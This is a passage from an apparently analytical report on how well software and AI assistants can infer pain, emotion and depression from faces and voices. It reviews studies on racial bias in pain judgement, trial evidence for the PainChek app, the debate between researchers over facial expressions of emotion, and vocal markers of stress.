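The researchers also asked participants how much pain-relieving cream each person should get. In the first experiment, participants recommended an average of 9.8 grams for Black faces and 10.6 grams for White faces. The difference in how participants saw pain on Black and White faces statistically accounted for about 0.18 grams of that gap, or less than a quarter, so most of the gap must have another explanation.

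These differences are small, and prescribing imaginary cream to a computer-generated face is very different from treating a patient. But the effect is consistent. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* pools 40 experiments by the same research group, with 6,252 participants, and finds the bias in both Black and White observers. *Assessing the speed and spontaneity of racial bias in pain perception* (Mende-Siedlecki, Goharzad and colleagues, 2022) finds that the bias appears even when people see a face for only 33 milliseconds, and is strongest for ambiguous expressions.

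Other groups have found similar problems among medical students and medical providers. Medical students in *Racial biases, facial trustworthiness, and resting heart rate variability* recognised pain more slowly on Black faces, judged it less intense, and said they were less likely to offer treatment. *Medical Providers Less Able to Detect Authentic Pain Among Black People*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes six studies in which 904 people tried to tell real pain from faked pain. Both medical providers and laypeople did worse when the person they were judging was Black.

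### Whether software removes the bias

Automated coding could remove some of this bias, because the Prkachin–Solomon formula has no term for race. The best evidence is *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, in which Chinese observers rated the pain of East Asian people lower than that of other groups, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each face had moved, as measured with FACS. A program that measured only the movements would have avoided that error.

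To do this, the program has to detect movements equally well on every kind of face. Software usually begins by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. In 2019, Asgarian and colleagues published a study of the limitations and biases of this step in older adults with dementia. An automatic pain score would be most useful for these people, and commercial apps such as PainChek are aimed at them. To check for racial bias, a developer could borrow a method from Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues and change a face's skin tone while keeping its expression fixed, to see whether the score changes.

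Many systems don't use the formula and instead learn to estimate pain from labelled examples. If the labels are observers' ratings, and the observers missed a Black patient's pain, the patient's face will be labelled as showing no pain. The model will learn to repeat the mistake, and a test against similar ratings won't reveal it. Labels based on self-report avoid this particular problem.

Even with perfect detection and honest labels, a program would still be unfair to some people, because some faces move more than others for the same reported pain. *Sex differences in facial expressions of pain* (Schneider, Lautenbacher and Kunz, 2024) combined seven experiments with 392 people in total, in which the heat was adjusted to each person's pain threshold. Women and men gave the same pain ratings on average, but women's faces moved moderately more (0.40 standard deviations). Among people reporting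 equal pain, a program that used one cut-off for everyone would tend to miss more men than women. Separate cut-offs for men and women wouldn't remove the unfairness, because faces also varied enormously within each sex.

Self-control may also affect how much pain a face shows. In *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses*, older adults who were good at suppressing automatic responses showed less pain on their faces, and their expressions increased little as the stimulus grew stronger. The researchers speculate that observers could underestimate these people's pain.

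### Why a still face is weak evidence

A pained face and a still face are not equally informative. How far either should change an estimate depends on how common it is among people with and without pain:

$$\text{new odds of pain} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p(\text{face} \mid \text{pain})}{p(\text{face} \mid \text{no pain})}$$

In the filament experiment, observers saw pain on 54% of the faces when students rated their pain at 30 or more. The experiment had no proper comparison group without pain, so suppose that observers would also see pain on 10% of the faces of people who felt none. If there is a 50% chance that someone is in pain of this strength, seeing pain on their face raises the chance to 84%, and seeing none lowers it only to 34%. For pain rated below 30, seeing pain raises the chance from 50% to 68%, and seeing none lowers it only to 47%.

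However, a pained face is weaker evidence of pain when false alarms are more common. If bright sunlight or a bad smell made observers see pain on the faces of 30% of people who weren't in pain, a pained face would raise the chance of the stronger pain from 50% to only 64%.

In line with this asymmetry, Kunz and colleagues recommend that an observer or a program look first for narrowed eyes, then for the other movements, and treat pain as more likely if they appear. If none appear but there is good reason to suspect pain, they advise further tests. For an assistant, the simplest test is to ask the user. If a user says their shoulder hurts, a still face is almost no reason to doubt them.

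## How do clinical pain-scoring apps work, and how well?

An assistant can ask a user whether something hurts, but many people with advanced dementia can't answer. Their pain often goes untreated, and carers may mistake its effects for aggression. The Australian company PainChek sells an app of the same name to help carers notice pain. According to the company's *PCK Quarterly update* (2025), users had completed 14.6 million assessments by September 2025.

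### An assessment step by step

Suppose a carer is assessing a woman with advanced dementia just after helping her out of a chair. The carer points a phone at her face for three seconds while the software checks for nine movements. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) lists the six movements in the Prkachin–Solomon formula and three others: parted lips, a mouth stretched sideways, and the pulled-up lip corners of a smile. Each movement adds one point, however strong it is.

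The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds a point. Nine are about the voice (such as groaning or crying), seven about movement, seven about behaviour, four about activity and six about the body. The app adds everything up and reports no pain for a total of 0 to 6, mild pain for 7 to 11, moderate pain for 12 to 15, and severe pain for 16 or more. The whole assessment takes about a minute.

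In this made-up case, the scan finds lowered brows, tightened eyelids and parted lips, which score 3 points. The carer ticks crying and loud talk (2), restlessness and moving away (2), aggression, fear of touch and distress (3), resisting care (1) and rapid breathing (1). The total is 12, so the app reports moderate pain.

The face alone cannot produce that result, because all nine facial movements together score 9, which counts as mild pain. A mild score requires at least seven of them at once. The user who says "I'm fine" with a tense brow would score one point, or two with tightened eyelids, and the app would report no pain.

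In practice, faces score far below the maximum of nine points. In *Faces of pain in dementia*, Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022) analysed 22,194 PainChek assessments of 3,144 people. When the app reported severe pain, the most common facial movement, tightened eyelids, was present only 48.6% of the time, and the next two about 42% of the time. The automated face analysis therefore supplied fewer than 4 points on average towards a total of at least 16, and most of the score came from the carer's checklist.

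*A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018) explains that the developers chose yes-or-no questions because carers find it hard to judge whether a behaviour is mild, moderate or severe. However, this means a slight frown counts as much as a deep one. Six questions also depend on knowing how the person has behaved over the past week, and two ask about painful injuries and painful medical conditions, so a resident with arthritis may score a point however she looks or behaves at the time.

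The carer's own biases can also affect the score through the checklist. In a 2023 review for Canadian health services, Brett and Severn describe a study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total scores than non-Indigenous residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the automated facial score. This offers some support for the hope that software can avoid observers' racial bias, but PainChek's software determines only 9 of the 42 points.

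### Early studies and the US trial

Most studies of PainChek compare it with the Abbey Pain Scale, which is designed for people who can't report their pain. An observer rates six things from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe): vocal sounds, facial expression, body language, behaviour, physiological changes such as sweating, and physical changes such as injuries. The total ranges from 0 to 18 and is again divided into four bands.

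In the first studies, PainChek scores closely matched scores on the Abbey scale. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 in two Australian studies with 74 people in total. In a later analysis of data from the second study, which had 34 participants, PainChek and the Abbey scale agreed 95% of the time on whether someone was in pain. Babicova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 among 22 residents of a British care home.

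Those figures somewhat overstate how well the app works. The developers had set PainChek's bands by calibrating them against the Abbey scale, so some agreement between the two was expected. Every study Brett and Severn reviewed had company funding or company researchers, and none had more than 40 participants. A correlation also shows only that two scores rise and fall together, so two scales can correlate while putting the same person in different bands.

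PainChek's support page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* summarises the pivotal US study, which tested the bands directly and whose results PainChek submitted to regulators. Researchers enrolled 104 residents of five nursing homes, all with moderate to severe dementia and unable, in a caregiver's judgement, to report pain reliably. They excluded anyone who could not fully move their face, for example because of facial palsy. One rater used PainChek while another used the Abbey scale, and neither knew the other's result or the resident's earlier scores. The raters assessed each resident up to ten times, at rest and after movement.

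The main analysis covered 103 residents. The retest column shows how often a second PainChek assessment gave the same band as the first.

| Band | Agreement with Abbey scale (95% confidence interval) | Target | Met? | Same band on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% (88.7–96.8) | Interval entirely above 85% | Yes | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% (62.0–76.1) | Interval entirely above 73% | No | 56% |
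| Moderate | 75% (65.4–86.8) | Estimate above 73% | Yes | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% (66.7–100) | Estimate above 73% | Yes | 25% |

PainChek missed its target for mild pain. The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet because only the estimate had to exceed 73%, not the whole interval around it. Under the stricter rule, the app would have missed all three targets for detecting pain and met only the target for identifying its absence.

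The first and second PainChek assessments gave the same pain band 66.7% of the time. Only a quarter of the residents whom the app first rated as in severe pain got that rating again on the retest. Some of these changes in rating may reflect real changes in pain, and there were few severe cases. The company warns that the app's ability to assess severe pain is uncertain.

A conference abstract on the same trial, *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), makes the severe band look even weaker. It reports predictive values, which measure how often the app's results matched the Abbey scale. Only 38.3% of the app's "severe" results matched, which Mak and colleagues attribute to the small number of cases. Its "no pain" results matched 75.5% of the time, so in about a quarter of those assessments the other rater had seen some pain. The second figure worries me more,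 because a false "severe" at least prompts someone to look again.

### Why agreement is not measurement

Suppose the woman in the earlier example was terrified of being lifted but not in pain. She would cry, shout, pull away, resist and breathe fast, so she would still score 12 points on PainChek. A second observer using the Abbey scale might give her 2 out of 3 each for vocal sounds, facial expression, body language and behaviour. That total of 8 also counts as moderate pain, so the two scales would agree even though she was in no pain.

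Two observer scales can agree closely even if neither tracks what people feel. In the nursing-home study by van der Steen and colleagues, two such scales agreed well with each other but hardly at all with the residents' own reports.

The Abbey scale is also a weak benchmark. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found only limited evidence for it overall, and reports reliability of 0.66 to 0.68 when the same observer repeated the assessment. In the US trial, its retest reliability was 0.59, against 0.73 for PainChek, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

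The choice of scale can greatly affect whether a patient is rated as being in pain. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared PainChek with the Abbey scale and a third observer scale, PAINAD, in 63 people with dementia in a London hospital. At rest, the Abbey scale indicated pain in 43% of patients and PAINAD in 40%, but only 14% of PainChek ratings indicated pain. PainChek and Abbey scores correlated at 0.76, yet they put patients in the same pain band only 60% of the time. The study can't determine whether PainChek missed pain or the other scales counted other discomfort as pain.

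Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same pain band 78% of the time. But they chose "no pain" so often that they would have agreed about three-quarters of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sampson and colleagues also report 0.76 on a statistic designed for such lopsided ratings, and conclude that the app is valid and reliable. Agreement on the raw scores was 0.71, higher than the kappa for the bands.

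Defenders of the app can reply that no better standard exists. Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* that when patients can't report pain, developers lose the reference standard they need to train and test a tool. Carers still have to decide whether to give a painkiller, and without an imperfect scale they may have to guess.

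This is a good reason to use the app's score as a prompt to look more closely rather than as a measurement of pain. Researchers do have some indirect ways to check the scores. In the second Australian study, the average score rose from 8.3 at rest to 11.4 after movement, which is expected if moving hurts, though moving can also frighten people. A stronger test would compare scores after a painkiller and after a placebo. Researchers could also test the app on people with milder dementia who can still describe their pain. Sampson and colleagues say that self-report was not possible in their population, but 24 of the 62 patients whose dementia they graded had a mild or very mild form. Some of them might have been able to answer, although illness and an unfamiliar ward make communication harder.

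### What the FDA allows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the app in October 2025 only for non-verbal nursing home residents diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia. Its users must be trained professionals: doctors, nurses, certified nursing assistants, clinical psychologists, physical therapists or occupational therapists. The app is a prescription device, and the FDA permits it only as an adjunct, so professionals must interpret its score alongside all the other clinical information they have.

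The order also creates a new category, "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults", because no similar device was on the US market. Later products in this category must meet its special controls. Manufacturers must test accuracy and retest reliability in the intended patients against a relevant clinical reference standard. They must also document the algorithm and show that the intended users can operate the software and interpret its output from the instructions alone. The labelling must describe the test results, the people whose data trained the algorithm, and any groups for whom the software may not work. It must also explain the risks of misreading a score, which the FDA identifies as treating pain inappropriately because a score is too high and failing to treat it because a score is too low.

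The rule about groups matters because of whom the US trial excluded. If a stroke has left someone unable to move their face, the scan may add nothing to their score, however much pain they are in, and the trial provides no evidence about such people. The British study also excluded people with Parkinson's disease, which can reduce facial movement.

Australia is less restrictive. TGA's *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025), an advertising decision by the country's medicines and devices regulator, lets the company promote the app to carers as well as professionals. The approval also covers other healthcare settings and other communication disorders.

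### Tools that use only the face

Some newer tools rely on the face instead of a checklist. In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (2026), Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues tested one on 50 patients waking up after surgery in an Iranian hospital. The patients were fully alert, so the researchers could compare the tool's scores with self-reports, a comparison the PainChek studies did not make.

The system takes about five seconds to learn what each patient's face looks like at rest, then scores departures from that baseline. This should help with people whose brows are naturally low. It then multiplies the pain score by 1.3 if a separate emotion classifier labels the face angry, and by 0.7 if it labels the face happy. The emotion adjustment is doubtful because a patient who smiled through the pain would lose 30% of their score.

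The system's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.74, but a program that ignored the face would have done nearly as well. Pain fell steadily after surgery, from an average of 6.1 out of 10 in the first minute to 2.8 after half an hour. Giving every patient the average for that minute would have produced a correlation of about 0.7, calculated from the averages and spreads at each time.

The system also recognised only 44% of cases of severe pain. The researchers had excluded patients who needed rescue painkillers during the test, so the sample probably lacked some of the people in most pain. Tarkhan and colleagues recommend using the system only to supplement clinical judgement. They also cite another facial model, EDi Pain, whose correlation was 0.63 on a standard research dataset but 0.22 on 931 patients in an emergency department.

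PainChek's version for infants aged 1 to 12 months also uses only the face. It checks for six facial movements, and a score of 2 or more indicates pain. Hughes, Chivers and Hoti (2023), in *The Clinical Suitability of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Pain Assessment Tool*, tested it on videos of 40 infants having vaccinations. They used a known stimulus, the needle, as the reference standard. The app indicated pain in about 90% of the clips filmed just after the injection and no pain in about 91% of those filmed before any preparation began.

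That comparison was easy because it was between a baby in a parent's arms and a baby who had just had an injection. It can't show whether the app distinguishes pain from hunger or fright. The app's instructions tell users to rule out hunger, thirst, fear, tiredness, heat, cold and a dirty nappy, among other things, before a scan. Sada, Chivers and colleagues (2024), in *Parental Assessment of Postsurgical Pain in Infants at Home*, gave the app to parents whose sons had just been circumcised, and told them not to decide on painkillers from the score alone. Scores usually fell after the parents tried to relieve the pain. But the most common remedies were feeding and feeding with medicine, so some scores may have fallen because the baby was no longer hungry.

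### Whether patients fare better

A pain score is useful only if someone acts on it and the patient benefits. Brett and Severn found no study that had measured whether PainChek improved pain management.

Later evidence is encouraging but weak. Care England's *New research reveals PainChek AI powered pain assessment delivers measurable financial returns* describes a consultancy's analysis of three care providers, with more than 1,100 residents, in the six months before and after they adopted PainChek. It reports up to 50% fewer hospital admissions and up to 48% fewer falls. "Up to" may mean the best result among the three providers. Other changes in the homes could also explain the improvement, especially if managers bought the app because things had been going badly.

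An Australian hospital trial registered with the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry has a similar problem. It measures length of stay and falls, but compares its patients with those on the same two wards a year earlier.

If PainChek helps, the facial analysis might not be the reason, because staff who adopt it also get about two hours of training and start checking for pain regularly. In *Experiencing improved assessment and control of pain in end‐of‐life care*, staff at three Swedish nursing homes described improvements after they began using the Abbey scale systematically, without AI. A trial that randomly assigned homes to PainChek, a paper scale or their usual practice could separate these effects.

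### What a general assistant lacks

PainChek's scores are defensible in a nursing home largely because of the conditions under which they are used, and few of those conditions apply to an AI assistant on a kitchen counter.

| Clinical use of PainChek | A general assistant |
|---|---|
| The patients can't reliably report pain | Most users can |
| A trained person answers 33 of the 42 questions | Nobody supplies that information |
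| The carer chooses the moment, at rest and after movement | The assistant may be watching or listening at any time |
| The company has published error rates and exclusions | OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live reports no test of inferring emotion |
| A professional weighs the score against other evidence | The assistant may act on its estimate directly |
| In the trials, the patient or a representative agreed to the assessment | The user may not know that an assessment is happening |

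A developer could supply some of these, for instance by publishing error rates or telling users when the assistant makes an estimate. The first row is harder to address. PainChek also sells a version called Universal, for both patients who can report their pain and those who can't. *Digital Pain Assessment* describes nurses using it with patients who could report their pain. The nurses asked each patient for a number and typed it in, without scanning anyone's face.

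## Do facial movements reveal emotion or distress?

Researchers can cause pain of a chosen strength, but they can't set the strength of anger or grief. They can insult a volunteer or play a sad film, but then they have to check whether it worked, usually by asking. The evidence on emotion is therefore weaker than the evidence on pain, and psychologists disagree about how to interpret it.

### The common view and its critics

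People who think that faces show feelings usually have six emotions in mind: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They think each has its own expression, so someone who sees a scowl can infer anger. Barrett and colleagues call this the common view, and it owes much to Paul Ekman. Few researchers, if any, think that every angry person scowls. Those who believe in typical expressions attribute the exceptions to outside influences, such as a habit of hiding anger from one's boss or a local custom about which feelings to show. Their opponents doubt that an emotion has one typical expression. They think an angry person might scowl, laugh or stare, depending on the situation and what the person wants from it.

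An assistant has the same difficulty whichever side is right. If an angry user isn't scowling, the camera records the same calm face whether the user suppressed a scowl or never felt like scowling.

Barrett and her four co-authors came from different theoretical traditions. Using the four tests described earlier, they reached these verdicts on the faces people make spontaneously:

| Test | What passing would mean for anger | Result |
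|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people usually scowl | Weak |
| Specificity | People who are not angry seldom scowl | Mostly unknown |
| Generalisability | Both hold across studies and cultures | No studies of people in small, remote societies |
| Validity | Independent evidence confirms the anger | Almost never tested |

"Weak" evidence means the expected face appears 20% to 39% of the time, while strong evidence requires at least 70%. These thresholds come partly from Dacher Keltner, a prominent defender of the view that emotions have typical facial expressions, so Barrett's group did not invent them to favor its own conclusion. A defender of that view could still object that Keltner proposed the thresholds for a different measure, how often observers choose the expected label for a face.

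### How often the expected face appears

Angry people scowl about 25% of the time, according to Barrett in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The rest of the time they may cry, smile or widen their eyes. People also scowl when they aren't angry, such as when they are concentrating. Nobody has a good average for how often this happens, because most studies don't report it.

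Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that measured both emotions and faces. On average, the complete predicted expression accompanied its emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were included. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and that of the predicted expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions studied do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

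In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology.

Both readings are reasonable because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, so it can support a theory of emotion. But its square is 0.09, which means that how strongly people's faces moved accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how strongly they felt. An assistant could therefore infer very little about one user's feelings from how strongly their face moves.

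Some of the remaining variation depends on who else is there. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, and all eight were interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he reported being. A user who is alone may likewise be delighted without smiling. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* argues more generally that no single study shows that these smiles indicate only felt happiness.

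People's faces move when they are alone, but few of these movements track the feelings they report. In *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, participants watched films chosen to evoke surprise, amusement, disgust or sadness. Of the 20 action units the researchers could observe, only three were significantly linked to reported feelings: the raised inner brow, the tightened eyelid and the raised upper lip. The last two are also in the Prkachin–Solomon pain formula.

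Sport provides the best evidence for a closer link. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* followed tennis players through competitive matches. After a player won a point, the correlation between how good they felt and how strongly they expressed it was 0.58. After a lost point, the correlation for negative feelings was 0.64. These figures compare each player's reactions across points, so they exclude differences between expressive and reserved people. The researchers also analysed won and lost points separately, so they already knew what the player was reacting to. Tennis players also shout and clench their fists, so facial movements may account for only part of these correlations. Still, an assistant with detailed information about a user and what had just happened might do much better than the pooled studies suggest.

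### What actors do with an angry scene

Ordinary volunteers asked to pose "anger" may copy a stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) therefore used 604 photographs of professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz gave each actor a detailed scene to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley.

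A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions. Three experts coded the faces by hand because software systematically miscoded some action units. The researchers could then check whether actors in the angry scenes made the facial expression predicted for anger.

Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenes, and half of all scowls came from scenes that were not about anger. The expressions predicted for fear, happiness and surprise did better, with moderate reliability and specificity. Actors used the predicted expressions no more often in more intense scenes, and the share of those expressions that appeared in scenes about a different emotion rose from 58% to 77% on average, possibly because intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once.

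A scowl was still informative. Raters had classed 128 of the 604 scenes as angry, so guessing "angry" for every scene would be right 21% of the time, while guessing it only for scowls would be right about half the time. But the scenes were dramatic, and anger is presumably rarer in everyday life. The actors were also pretending, and the photographer may have preferred unusual expressions to typical ones when choosing pictures for the book.

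Le Mau and colleagues then tested what context adds by having one new group rate the faces alone and another rate each face together with its scene. Ratings of face and scene together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). The scene had the larger effect for every emotion except anger. So people who know the situation rely mostly on that and use the face to adjust their judgement. An assistant that has just heard about an argument at work has something like the scene, but one with only a camera is in the same position as the group that saw faces alone.

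### Distress without a named emotion

An assistant may not need to tell anger from sadness if it only has to notice that something is wrong. Research on babies suggests that faces may be a better guide to general distress than to specific emotions. In a 1983 experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers gave seven-month-olds a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Members of the same team later concluded that these facial movements accompany unpleasantness and distress in general.

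Even a broad label like "distress" needs evidence that the person is distressed. Barrett and colleagues also describe an ultrasound study in which researchers saw 20-week fetuses knit their brows and called this an expression of distress. But the mothers were resting, the scans were brief, and nothing was disturbing the fetuses, which also appeared to smile between frowns.

### Shared expressions in six million videos

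The other side of the debate has far larger datasets. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) summarises a *Nature* study by Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues of six million public videos from 144 countries.

Researchers trained a neural network to predict the emotion words that people chose for faces in short clips, and kept the 16 expressions it predicted best. They ran it on three million videos recorded on phones, while a second network identified the situation, such as a wedding or a firework display. Faces that the first network labelled "awe" appeared more often at fireworks, "amusement" at practical jokes, and "triumph" at sporting events. Because the second network also processed the faces, the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, identifying the situations from titles and descriptions alone, and found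 the same pattern. About 70% of the associations between expressions and situations were common to the 12 world regions they compared.

This result would be very hard to explain if faces varied without any shared pattern. Critics object mainly to the labels. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the people who labelled the training clips were all English speakers in India. Barrett notes that they had to choose from emotion words such as "anger", with no option like "scowl", so the network may have learned the labellers' beliefs about faces. I think this objection is right about the names but does less to undermine the pattern, because a network with biased names for faces would still have to find similar faces at fireworks in different parts of the world.

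More seriously, nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The network associated "pain" faces with weightlifting, for example. Some lifters may have been in pain, but a person straining under a heavy bar can make much the same face without hurting.

Cowen told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". Keltner and his colleague Daniel Cordaro concede in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they now include the voice, gaze, touch and body movement in their account. Barrett called the use of video and context "absolutely a step forward", and she accepts in her review that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. The two sides disagree much more about what emotions are than about whether a camera can identify them from a face.

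Later work by Cowen's group reduced the problem with the labels. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to photograph themselves copying expressions and to rate in their own language what each expression conveyed. A network trained on the copies could not rely on the age, sex or surroundings of the person in the original picture, because many different people had copied it. It found 28 distinct kinds of facial meaning, with strong evidence that 21 of them are universal. Brooks and colleagues state that they studied what faces convey to others, regardless of what the person making the face felt.

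### One face or the average of many

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) compared facial expressions with self-reports. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, filmed themselves watching short videos of things like births, accidents and pets, and chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt. This produced 45,231 recordings. People and software then annotated the expressions, and a statistical model used the annotations to predict the reported feelings.

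| Faces used for the prediction | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One person's reaction | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| The average of many people's reactions | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The numbers are correlations with the average feeling that a video evoked in that country. The second row shows the model's estimated performance with large groups. A film studio could use such a system to learn whether audiences find a scene funny, but an assistant usually has only a single reaction from one user.

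Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out. If one reaction captures a share $s$ of the variation in how people typically react, then $N$ people's reactions together capture

$$s_N = \frac{N s}{1 + (N-1)s}$$

For American participants $s$ was 0.145, so one person's reaction captured 14.5% and ten would capture about 63%. For Japanese participants $s$ was only 0.031, and ten would capture about 24%.

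Even the lower row of correlations is between each person's face and the feelings reported by other people who had watched the same video. The link between someone's face and their own feelings could be stronger than 0.26, since two people can react differently to the same clip. But it could be weaker in users who want to hide a feeling. After people in a pilot said they were suppressing their reactions, Cowen and colleagues told participants to "use your face expressively" so that others could understand their feelings.

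### What a high benchmark score measures

A model can score well on a test of facial emotion and still be poor at telling what people feel. Many tests use posed faces, and people who pose an emotion produce the predicted expression much more often than people who feel it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that posers may be showing what they believe an emotion looks like, in which case a model trained on those pictures would learn that belief. *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, a 2025 review, argues for using spontaneous faces instead and describes the link between felt emotions and facial displays as weak and variable.

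Giving people a list of answers can also raise their scores. When Westerners match posed faces to a short list of emotion words, they choose the expected word about 85% of the time. Barrett and colleagues rate the agreement in such tests as moderate to strong, but only weak to moderate when people must supply their own word. A list of emotions also gives people no way to answer that a face expresses none. Likewise, a program that must choose among six emotions will assign one to a user who is only squinting to read a recipe.

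Current multimodal models, which take in video, sound and text together, can use context and don't have to choose from a short list of emotions. In MME-Emotion, a 2025 benchmark built from short video clips, the best of 20 models scored below 40% at recognising emotions. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do far better. But where observers supplied the labels, even a perfect score would still measure only agreement with observers, not what the people in the clips felt.

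In a more useful test, researchers would film people going about their day and ask them privately what they felt. They would then compare how well two models estimated those feelings, one with the video and one with only the transcript and a description of the situation. If seeing the face barely improved the estimates, an assistant would have little reason to use the camera.

### Whose faces mislead most

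Some groups of people have faces that are harder to interpret than average. In 2016, Rebecca Brewer and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to pose emotions, then showed the expressions to observers from both groups. The observers recognised the autistic people's expressions less often. Autistic observers did no better at this than the others, which suggests that autistic people do not share one alternative set of expressions that a developer could teach a model. A system would have to learn each person's face separately, using that person's honest reports of their emotions.

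Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face while leaving feelings intact. In a 2011 study, Linda Tickle-Degnen and colleagues showed 284 health practitioners in the United States and Taiwan video clips of patients with the disease. In both countries, practitioners judged patients with less mobile faces to be more depressed, less sociable and less mentally able. An assistant that learned from such judgements would mistake a symptom of a movement disorder for a sign of low mood.

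Facial palsy can have a similar effect. Kathleen Bogart and colleagues found in 2014 that observers rated people with severe facial paralysis as less happy than people with milder paralysis. People with facial paralysis who expressed more with their voices and bodies made a better impression. These findings support combining cues, and they are a reason to be cautious about any system that gives the face a fixed weight.

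Culture also matters, though perhaps less than critics of facial analysis sometimes imply. Participants in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* could produce all the standard expressions when copying photographs, but when responding to a written scenario, they clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise. Cowen and colleagues found that a model trained on Americans predicted poorly in Japan, and vice versa. Most of the difference disappeared once they adjusted for how intensely people in each country moved their faces. Joy and disgust, for example, were much less visible in Japan. A developer could make the same adjustment, but only 61 Japanese people took part in the study, and a country's average will still be wrong for many of its residents.

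People sometimes disagree about what a facial expression means, not just how intense it is. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Westerners call it fear. An assistant that mistook a threatening face for a fearful one might try to comfort someone who was angry with it.

### A passing expression and a lasting mood

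None of this evidence is about depression. Someone can laugh at a joke while depressed, or look miserable for an afternoon without being depressed. To infer a mood that lasts for weeks, a system needs many observations over time and some evidence that their pattern reflects mood rather than, say, tiredness or poor lighting.

In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth College described MoodCapture, an attempt to detect depression from phone photographs. Over 90 days, 177 people diagnosed with major depressive disorder answered a question about feeling down, depressed or hopeless, and their phones' front cameras took more than 125,000 photographs as they did so. The researchers used the positions of facial landmarks to predict participants' scores on a standard depression questionnaire, and also examined the lighting, camera angle, location and objects in view. Dartmouth reported an accuracy of 75%.

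The photographs came from ordinary life and the reference standard was self-report, so this was a more realistic test than most of those on momentary emotion. But everyone in the study had already been diagnosed with depression, so the system was separating worse periods from better ones, which is a different task from finding depressed people among an assistant's users. Each photograph also showed someone reading a question about their mood, and their face might look different when they were checking the weather. The person was about to answer that question anyway, and using their answer would be a simpler way to learn their mood.

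Background details could help or mislead such a system. A photograph taken in bed at noon may well be a sign of low mood, but it could also mean that the person works nights. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who studies automated facial analysis, told Scientific American that he could measure the severity of depression "within a specific context like a clinical interview", but not detect it in people on the street. In an interview, everyone answers similar questions in a similar setting, and a clinician hears what they say.

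## Does a voice reveal mood, stress or depression?

Several companies have built software meant to detect stress or depression from about a minute of speech. A high score can come from the speaker's words or from their tone. The difference matters for a user who wants to hide a feeling, because words are easier to control than tone.

### How stress and depression could change a voice

Speaking takes muscle control, breath and timing, and a person's mental state could affect all three. *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments* (Topalian, Elbeji and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways stress could affect the voice. The vagus nerve, which helps regulate the body's response to stress, also affects tension in the muscles of the larynx, where the vocal folds vibrate to produce sound. Stress can also disturb breathing, and researchers have linked cortisol,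 a stress hormone, to changes in the voice.

Depression can slow a person's movements, a symptom called psychomotor retardation. *DepFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this symptom with quieter and less precise speech. People in a depressive episode also tend to hesitate more, pause longer and more often, and speak more slowly.

Software can look for these changes by measuring features like the ones below, but each feature can change for other reasons.

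| Feature | What it measures | Another reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate | Asking a question |
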